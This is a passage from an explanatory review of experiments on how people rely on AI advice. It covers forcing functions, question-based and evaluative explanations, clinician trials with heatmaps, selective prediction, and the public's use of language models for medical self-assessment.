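| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
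| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Over-reliance fell by 16 percentage points, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 points on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, but it rose by only one. By this rough calculation, the forcing designs made people about five points less accurate when the AI was right. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which works best.

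Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off, in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The differences in the direct comparisons were small. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted them less (3.72 against 3.91) and were less willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but these two differences could be due to chance. The other evidence for a trade-off is that people who trusted or liked their system more did worse when it was wrong. That correlation could appear even if every design were equally popular, because people who trust an adviser are more likely to follow its mistakes.

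The researchers also divided participants by "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers, including the replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait and from 3% to 6% among those who scored low. The second increase was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions mostly help people who already like to think, and could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is thin, because a significant gain in only one group does not show that the groups differ, and both improved about equally at picking the ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). High scorers also trusted the forcing designs less, while trust among low scorers stayed at 3.93.

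### Explanations in the form of questions

A question can direct people's thinking to a specific point, which a delay alone does not do. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had an AI phrase its explanation as a question. Their 204 participants judged whether arguments about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got no feedback, some an ordinary explanation of the AI's verdict, and some a question that pointed to the relevant step in the argument.

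Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, reproduces one example, an argument that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity because a British equality bill of 2010 was repealed. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions would fail too, but the reader still has to notice that it doesn't.

People who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed arguments than people who got explanations or no feedback. According to the MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want more information before deciding.

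However, the AI in this experiment was always correct, so the result does not show that questions protect people from bad advice. The questions may also have hinted at the answer, since asking "Does it follow?" often implies that it doesn't. A reader who took the hint would catch more flawed arguments without reasoning any better. That reader would also reject more sound arguments, so judging the method requires measuring accuracy on both kinds.

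### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a larger change, in which the system need not recommend anything. Miller imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Most AI advisers resemble Bluster, and in Miller's view a forcing function only delays Bluster's recommendation.

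Miller calls the alternative "hypothesis-driven support", or "evaluative AI". It draws on research suggesting that experts make decisions by using intuition to find a few likely options and then testing them. In a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Conventional explanations help little with this, because they justify the AI's answer and seldom include the evidence against it.

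Miller's main example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common and usually less dangerous cancer) and actinic keratosis (a patch of sun damage). It does not rank them. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma selects it and sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

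A tool can calculate this evidence with a measure called the weight of evidence, which Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used to put Miller's proposal into practice:

weight = log [ P(sign | diagnosis) / P(sign | any other diagnosis) ]

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative one counts against it. With logarithms to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds. Suppose the three diagnoses are equally common, and that 60% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 20% of melanomas and 10% of actinic keratoses. (These figures are invented.) The average for the other two diagnoses is 15%, so bleeding gives basal cell carcinoma a weight of log(60/15) = +2. Similar invented figures for two other signs produce this table:

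| Sign | Basal cell carcinoma | Melanoma | Actinic keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes bleeds | +2.0 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Asymmetric shape | −1.3 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Recent change of colour | −0.8 | +2.0 | −2.0 |

The doctor who began with basal cell carcinoma sees that two of the three signs count against it, then checks melanoma and finds that the same two signs support it. A conventional adviser would have named melanoma and pointed to the shape and colour, and the doctor might have reached the same diagnosis without seeing that the bleeding counts against melanoma. The doctor can also discount a sign they know is irrelevant. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in the image, which the model might weight heavily. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind, which displays evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses.

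### Testing the proposal

Le and colleagues tested the approach with 302 members of the public, who judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about six of the houses. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it, and another saw only that evidence. The hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but not the model's answer.

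| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence with the answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Hiding the answer reduced agreement with the model's mistakes, but people who could not tell which price the evidence supported also rejected many correct answers. Showing the evidence on all three prices avoided most of that loss and took no more time. The hypothesis-driven group had a significantly better Brier score than the others, which is the average squared gap between how likely people thought their answer was to be right and whether it was right (1) or wrong (0). None of the groups scored well, since giving every answer a 50% chance of being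 right would have scored 0.25.

In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. People in the hypothesis-driven group referred to the model's evidence more often than the others did, and some noticed when it supported two prices about equally. But for one house, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price although the true price was high, and everyone in that group chose medium. Withholding a recommendation does not help much when the evidence clearly favours the wrong answer the model would have recommended.

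In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 participants to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The GPT-4 outputs used to help participants were right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who got a recommendation, people who explored the evidence without one, and people who worked alone, but the mistakes they made did differ.

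To see how equally accurate people can differ, suppose two forensic analysts each check 100 files, half of which match a suspect. One correctly reports 45 matches but also reports 15 false ones. The other reports 35 true matches and 5 false ones. Both are right about 80 files, but the first makes three times as many false accusations. Signal detection theory, which Benk and Miller used, separates an analyst's ability to tell matches from non-matches (*d′*) from the amount of evidence the analyst requires before reporting a match (*c*):

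d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

*H* is the share of true matches the analyst reports, *F* is the share of non-matches the analyst wrongly reports as matches, and *Z* converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Both analysts have a *d′* of about 1.8. The first has a *c* of −0.38 and the second +0.38, so the first requires less evidence to report a match.

In the experiment, recommendations lowered the threshold *c* by 0.19 compared with working alone, and by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people working alone. When people had both a recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives, the threshold still fell by 0.21.

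The shift that Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias" was not necessarily harmful. A *c* of zero is neutral, and people working alone had an estimated *c* of 1.16, so they were very reluctant to report a theme. The recommendations probably made people less reluctant without making them reckless. Whether that is good depends on whether false alarms or misses do more harm. A lower threshold is dangerous if it leads to false accusations, but could be welcome in cancer screening.

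They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants' knowledge of the task did not affect their threshold. The data are not enough to show this, because the participants were members of the public. Experts might have similar thresholds to novices when working alone but change them less in response to advice.

Other results are also mixed. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which showing physicians evidence for and against a diagnosis did little to improve their accuracy. The physicians valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their decisions, which is worrying if they were no more often right. In the loan-approval experiment, people who used the steered chat, which prompted them about the features behind their own decision,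 were far more likely to give in to wrong advice than people given no explanation. But that chat came with a recommendation, so the experiment did not fully test Miller's proposal.

### Ten kinds of question

The user of a hypothesis-driven tool still has to think of a hypothesis to test. A tool could prompt the user with questions, as a teacher does in Socratic questioning, which examines someone's reasoning by asking about its assumptions, evidence and consequences. To work out which questions might suit AI-assisted decisions, Fischer and colleagues combined a classification of Socratic questions for the classroom with a bank of more than 50 questions that users commonly ask about AI systems.

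Designers normally use that bank to find an explanation that answers a user's question. Fischer and colleagues did the reverse, turning explanations into questions for the user. For example, if a feature-importance chart shows that a missed payment raised the predicted risk, the system asks whether the missed payment is relevant in this case. The table lists their ten types of question, with examples that a lender's system might ask the officer handling Ines's application.

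| Subject of the question | Example for Ines's application |
|---|---|
| Information about the case | When did she miss the payment, and why? |
| Relevance of the data | Does the missed payment matter if she has since made it? |
| The dataset | Did the model learn from enough borrowers like her? |
| Link between data and recommendation | Does it follow from her income that she will default? |
| Alternatives | Could she afford a smaller loan? |
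| The officer's own assumptions | What makes you think she will not repay? |
| Preferences of the people affected | How soon does she need the money? |
| Consequences | What will happen to her if you refuse? |
| Possible changes | Could she pay off one of her debts first? |
| The model's behaviour | How close is she to an income at which the prediction jumps? |

Several of these questions concern facts that the model does not have. A chart of the model's reasoning would never lead the officer to ask why Ines missed a payment. Fischer and colleagues give a medical example in which a patient's record includes the number of previous spine operations but not when they took place or where on the spine. Both details can affect whether another operation will work.

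An orthopaedic surgeon, an orthopaedic researcher and three education researchers thought the questions would be useful. The surgeon and the orthopaedic researcher expected them to counteract habits formed by seeing many similar patients in a day, but warned that questions should "help and not irritate". The conversations were short and informal, and Fischer and colleagues leave testing whether the questions improve decisions for future work. The answers could also be wrong. An officer who asks why Ines missed a payment may hear a plausible excuse and give it too much weight.

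### Whether the extra effort pays

Busy people may resent these interruptions and switch them off. The findings on time are mixed. In the house-price experiment, exploring the evidence took no longer than reading a recommendation, but in Benk and Miller's study it took 48.5 seconds per decision instead of 28.9. At that rate, an officer with 100 applications would need an extra 33 minutes.

It is also unclear whether people would accept the extra effort. Buçinca and colleagues expect fewer people to use forcing designs, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites a study in which some intensive care and emergency physicians preferred a summary of the relevant information to a risk score that could challenge their authority. Miller's audience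 also preferred Prudence, but they were choosing between imaginary friends and didn't have to make the extra effort. Participants in the meal, house-price and word-puzzle experiments used whichever design the researchers assigned them, so those studies can't show how many people would avoid the effort if given the choice. Miller accepts that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. He recommends the approach only for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think.

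Even for people who cooperate, the benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the house-price experiment, replacing the recommendation with evidence on all three prices reduced agreement with wrong answers by 21 percentage points and raised disagreement with right ones by 7. The model was wrong half the time, so the gain outweighed the loss. If these rates stayed the same for a more accurate model, and everyone who departed from a wrong answer found the right one, the recommendation would produce more correct decisions than the evidence whenever the model was wrong less than about 24% of the time. If following bad advice did four times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the break-even point would fall to about 7%. Friction is therefore easiest to justify where the AI is often wrong or its mistakes are especially harmful.

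Microsoft warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's users. Buçinca and colleagues suggest interrupting people only in the few cases where an interruption is likely to improve the decision. This would save time and might annoy people less, but the system would need to predict which cases those are, and it would miss some if it relied only on the AI's confidence.

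## Doctors deciding with explained predictions

Most experiments on reliance recruited members of the public, who had little besides the explanation to check an AI's advice against. Doctors can check it against their training and what they know about the patient. They have also long wanted explanations, and ranked them first in the MYCIN team's 1980 survey. In trials with clinicians, accurate predictions usually improve decisions, but explanations tend to add little on average and rarely keep clinicians from being misled by a wrong prediction.

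### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Good evidence is scarce. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) found a low risk of bias in only eight of 51 studies of explained AI in medical imaging, and the most rigorous of the eight tested people who were not medical experts. In another of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the heatmap was added, but the second gain could be due to chance. A review of AI for kidney disease, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026), reports that none of the studies using methods such as SHAP had thoroughly tested the explanations with clinicians.

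An average can hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image. Their average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with a model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 days when they also saw which parts of the image resembled the model's training images, but this further reduction was not significant. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Neither experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit. Participants became slightly more confident when they saw explanations, but they would have made smaller errors by copying the model, whose average error was 9.4 days. The task was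 unfamiliar because sonographers normally measure a foetus instead of judging its age by eye.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a trial that gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

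| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (top answer) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step format produced a significant gain over working alone. It also beat the diagnosis without reasoning by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helped radiologists to judge whether GPT-4 was right. However, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, although they followed correct ones more often.

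Part of the gain also came from better advice. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it just gave a diagnosis, and that one extra correct answer could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The advantage remained significant after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but not when they kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though this left out the cases where the format might matter most. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (2026), an editorial, recommends keeping the predictions the same and varying only the explanation, so that differences in accuracy don't affect the comparison.

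The list of five diagnoses did worst, although considering several diagnoses is standard medical practice and Miller also favours showing several unranked options. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years developed pain in it, and scans showed a mass there and tumours in her liver and spine. She had a melanoma that began in the eye. GPT-4's step-by-step answer used the long blindness to reach that diagnosis, but its list of five did not include melanoma. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking about what it leaves out. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 was wrong about only seven cases with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning, and these were not all the same cases.

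In a study of skin diseases published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xuhai Xu and colleagues gave primary care clinicians and members of the public AI advice with several kinds of explanation. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the clinicians resisted incorrect advice and performed best when they saw only the prediction. The public became more accurate mainly by deferring to the AI, and found vague explanations more convincing. However, Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion, particularly if it came with an explanation written by a language model.

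### A heatmap that pointed at the wrong place

An explanation might still be worthwhile if it exposed a serious fault in a model. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this safeguard in a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the study.

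The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions. For three of these six patients, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had most influenced the model.

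| Change from 73% accuracy without AI, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps showed evidence of the bias. When the model had used age to predict pneumonia, they highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. A clinician who noticed this could have ignored the prediction and been as accurate as without AI. But clinicians who saw the heatmaps were still only about 64% accurate with the biased model. They were 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw only its predictions, a difference that was not significant. The true benefit could have been as large as 7.2 points, but even that would have left most clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

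To catch the fault, a clinician had to know that the colours marked what the model had used, notice that they were in the wrong place, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. A heatmap highlighting the collarbone does not show that the model relied on age. A sentence explaining that the model had predicted pneumonia because the patient was over 80 might have worked better, but the study did not test one.

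A smaller study suggests that explanations may make clinicians a little more cautious about wrong predictions. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Wrong predictions lowered their confidence by an average of 0.15 points with an explanation and 0.06 without one, but both figures were highly uncertain.

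### Hiding the predictions that are wrong

A system could instead withhold predictions that are likely to mislead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who treated patients with the same breathing problem. Each treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the system replaced some predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, and they also hid a few correct ones for realism.

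The table covers only the decisions for which the system had marked a prediction for withholding.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Before starting, clinicians had to confirm that a withheld prediction could be either positive or negative for the condition. Some may still have taken the message that a prediction was withheld as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or concentrated on the conditions whose predictions they could see. Jabbour and colleagues warn that missing a treatment can do more harm in these patients than giving an unnecessary one.

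The harm seemed to depend on experience with decision-support tools. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used one at work and by only 2 among those who had. However, the researchers did not test this difference, and the two groups also differed in age and profession. Withholding would probably work less well in practice than in the study, because a real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. Every clinician also worked without AI first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison with later cases.

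### Bargaining over treatment for sepsis

Doctors eventually find out whether a diagnosis was right, but they often still disagree about which treatment was best. For example, they treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and vasopressor drugs to keep up the patient's blood pressure, but often can't know which combination would have been best for a particular patient.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from hospital records. Their AI, trained on the records of 18,143 patients, sorted patients into 750 groups by condition. For each group, it recommended whichever of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses it estimated would save the most lives. The clinicians treated one patient without AI, one with only a written recommendation,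 one with the recommendation and a feature-importance chart, and one with the recommendation and a chart comparing five treatments. The researchers chose cases in which the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done.

Clinicians rated the AI's usefulness 0.83 points higher (out of 7) when they saw the feature-importance chart, and the chart raised their confidence more. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time however the recommendation was presented, compared with 33% when they had not seen it. Everyone saw the written recommendation before the charts, so part of the higher rating may come from growing familiarity with the tool.

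From the recordings, the researchers identified four ways of using the advice.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan throughout |
| Negotiate | 12 | Often took part of the advice, changed a dose or postponed a treatment |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

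Many of those who negotiated agreed to give fluids but not the drug, or planned to add the drug if the fluids did not work within a couple of hours. The two ratios for appropriate reliance can't describe such decisions, because they require a correct answer and count each person as either switching or holding firm. Some clinicians who ignored the advice still became less sure of their plan, though they followed it anyway.

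The feature-importance chart showed why the AI had put a patient in a particular group, but not why it recommended a treatment for that group. One clinician asked why low blood urea would favour fluids over vasopressors, could not find the answer in the chart or put the question to the AI, and went against the advice.

The clinicians also did not seem to work out when the AI was reliable. Sivaraman and colleagues observed that each person tended to have a fixed level of trust or scepticism, which seldom depended on the type of patient. They suggest that developers should validate the advice separately for specific types of patient rather than expect doctors to discover the error boundary for themselves. However, nobody would have learned much about that boundary from three or four cases without feedback.

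### A second opinion that doctors could question

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested an AI that, unlike the sepsis tool, could discuss its advice. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a written case and compare its diagnoses with the doctor's. It then listed where the two agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited the doctor to discuss it. Of the 70 American physicians who took part, 43 worked out their own answers with the usual reference sources before consulting the AI. The other 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their answers.

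Two graders, who did not know which answers came from which group, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps. Physicians scored 75% with only the usual sources and 82% after consulting the AI. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85%. GPT-4 alone scored about 87%. On diagnosis and next steps, consulting the AI raised the score in 52 of the 146 second-opinion cases and lowered it in 12.

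This was a clear improvement, but the conversation probably contributed little to it for many participants. Fourteen of the 43 physicians who answered first, and three of the other 27, never asked the AI anything beyond the required steps. All 14 still changed an answer after reading its analysis. No group received the analysis without the comparison and the invitation to talk, so the trial can't show what the comparison or the invitation contributed.

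Everett and colleagues attribute the gain to the way they structured the work, because physicians in an earlier trial with the same cases did not improve significantly when they could use an ordinary language model. But those physicians had to decide what to ask, while the new procedure ensured that everyone saw a full analysis of every case. Seeing that analysis may have been enough to produce the gain.

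The AI's opinion was also less independent than it looked. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it received them along with the case, compared with 3% when it went first. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may therefore be seeing their own opinion repeated. Asking the AI to answer before it sees the doctor's view would avoid this, but only if the doctor also commits to an answer before reading the AI's.

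### What pathologists want to know first

For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know much more about the model than the reasons for its individual predictions, including its known strengths and limits, what its developers had designed it to do best, and its medical point of view. Doctors usually know this kind of thing about a colleague they ask for a second opinion, such as whether the colleague tends to be cautious.

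An AI model's point of view comes from how people build it. Pathologists often disagree about how severe a cancer is, so a model trained on one group's judgements learns that group's standards. Developers also choose whether the model should miss fewer cancers or raise fewer false alarms. A heatmap of a single tissue sample doesn't show whose standards the model learned or which kind of error its developers chose to reduce.

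Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, describe how hard it was to answer these questions. Standard accuracy figures did not help, because pathologists did not know how often they themselves were wrong about the same kinds of case. Some pathologists wanted to know how the model handled crushed tissue, but the developers could not say, because nobody had labelled which samples were crushed. The developers later labelled such difficult cases and used the labels to improve the model and describe its limits.

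The team compared the model with general pathologists and found that it was especially good at telling the lowest grade of prostate cancer from the next one up, which pathologists sometimes confused. The training slides therefore told pathologists to consider the AI's suggestion carefully when they were unsure between the two grades and it suggested the lower one. This rule describes part of the error boundary in terms of what the pathologist is already thinking. The slides also warned of mistakes no human would make, such as marking half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy. Without the warning, a pathologist who saw such a mistake might stop trusting the model on cases it handles well.

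Twenty pathologists read the training slides before using the model for eight weeks, with a short reminder each week. They agreed with specialists more often and worked faster with the AI than without it, and said the rule about the two grades was the most useful part of the training. All of them had the training, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the slides. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) also valued explanations, but said their trust would depend on training, concrete cases and seeing the tool work consistently.

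### Validation or explanation

The sepsis clinicians wanted evidence that the AI worked, as well as training. Several said they would decide whether to trust it by reading how its developers had tested it, and one said a study in a leading medical journal showing that it improved outcomes would have persuaded them. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that such testing is a better safeguard than explanation. It recommends validating a model on patients from where it was developed and on patients from elsewhere, and advises against requiring explanations for clinical use.

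They object to explanations of single predictions, though they accept that explanations can help describe how a model behaves in general. A doctor looking at one patient usually can't tell whether an explanation is sound, and has to rely on intuition. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor may assume that the model recognised the kidney and assessed it as a doctor would, but the model may have responded to something else in the same area. The doctor interprets the heatmap using medical knowledge that the model may not have used, which makes the prediction seem better supported than it is. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, call the result "ersatz understanding".

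Heatmaps can also give an inaccurate picture of the model. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that researchers tested heatmaps on chest X-rays and found them too unreliable to validate individual decisions.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that a hospital does not have to choose between validating a model and explaining it. Validation measures how often a model is right across many patients, but a doctor has to decide about one. Suppose a hospital finds that a model is right for 90 of 100 patients. Its doctors can expect about ten errors per 100 patients, but do not know which predictions will be wrong. Validating the model on separate groups helps them see where errors are more likely. If it was right for 78 of the 80 younger patients and 12 of the 20 older ones, doctors should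 be more careful with older patients. They would still have to find eight errors among those 20, and could easily miss the two among the other 80.

Cinà and colleagues argue that an explanation can sometimes reveal a case where a usually reliable model is wrong. If it shows that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless, but the doctor finds that result worrying in this patient, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust the prediction. If doctors report many such cases, the hospital could also discover a fault that validation missed. Cinà and colleagues concede that this works better with records than with images, because a recorded value such as blood glucose means something by itself. Trials also have weaknesses, since their patients may differ from those a hospital treats and their results go out of date.

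They also answer the common comparison of AI to drugs, which doctors prescribe when trials show that they work, even if nobody knows why. In their view, a complex AI system is more like an X-ray machine, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate because someone has to understand how it can fail.

The reply is right about what validation leaves out, but the experiments offer little evidence that explanations provide it. The heatmaps in the *JAMA* study failed to protect clinicians even when the model's reasoning was plainly wrong. That study used images, where Cinà and colleagues expect explanations to be weakest. The sepsis study used the kind of medical records they prefer, but had no correct answers to show whether the clinicians' doubts were justified. A fair test of their claim would give doctors explained predictions based on medical records, with some of the predictions wrong.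 It would count how often odd-looking explanations led doctors to reject wrong predictions and how often they led doctors to reject right ones.

Some exceptions depend on facts that weren't among the model's inputs, so an explanation of how it used those inputs can't reveal them directly. Eleven of the 24 sepsis clinicians said they would next want to examine the patient, for example by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. One said this would provide "better quality data than the algorithm has available". Doctors can use such information only if they know the model lacks it. A list of the model's inputs, like the one in the pathologists' training slides, is enough to show them that.

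## Language models that give medical advice and explain their own answers

People who ask a language model about their own symptoms have to decide what to tell it and how to interpret the reply, without a doctor's knowledge of which symptoms matter or ability to examine a patient. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 1,298 UK adults could do this. Those who used a language model were no better at choosing the right kind of care than those who used their normal sources, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong.

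### Ten scenarios, three models

Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. The problems ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and the descriptions included details that didn't matter. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

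One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same two questions directly, without a participant.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
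|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People with other sources | roughly 47% | about 43% |

The last row is approximate. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a model, or about 47% if a third of the people with a model named one. The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Together they were right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. All four tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

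The large gap between the models and their users in naming conditions is partly a result of the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, and wrong conditions were not penalized. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances of a match. The course of action is a fairer comparison because models and users each gave a single answer. That gap was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it could be due to chance.

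### What people left out, and what they did with the replies

Given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but they did so in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. Fewer than 35% of participants included a relevant condition in their final answer, so the larger drop came after the model had named one.

To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out some of the information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them. Some participants also got narrow replies because they asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress.

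The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues point out that such inconsistency makes it hard for people to form a mental model of the system. A user who gets good advice once can't assume that a slightly different message will also get good advice.

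Replies that contained the right condition usually contained wrong ones too. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that people put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Two participants relied on the model's manner, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another took a better approach, holding back some symptoms and then checking the model's suggestions against them.

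Tests of medical knowledge did not predict these failures. The researchers also gave the models questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

### Whether newer models would do better

Participants used these models between August and October 2024, and the models of 2026 are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but did not know whether their users would do better too. Some later studies test newer models without measuring whether people understand their condition or choose the right care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models messages that imitated a patient's, but no patients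 took part. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults either an ordinary chatbot or one of two programs designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. People who used the specialised programs were more likely to feel prepared, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive.

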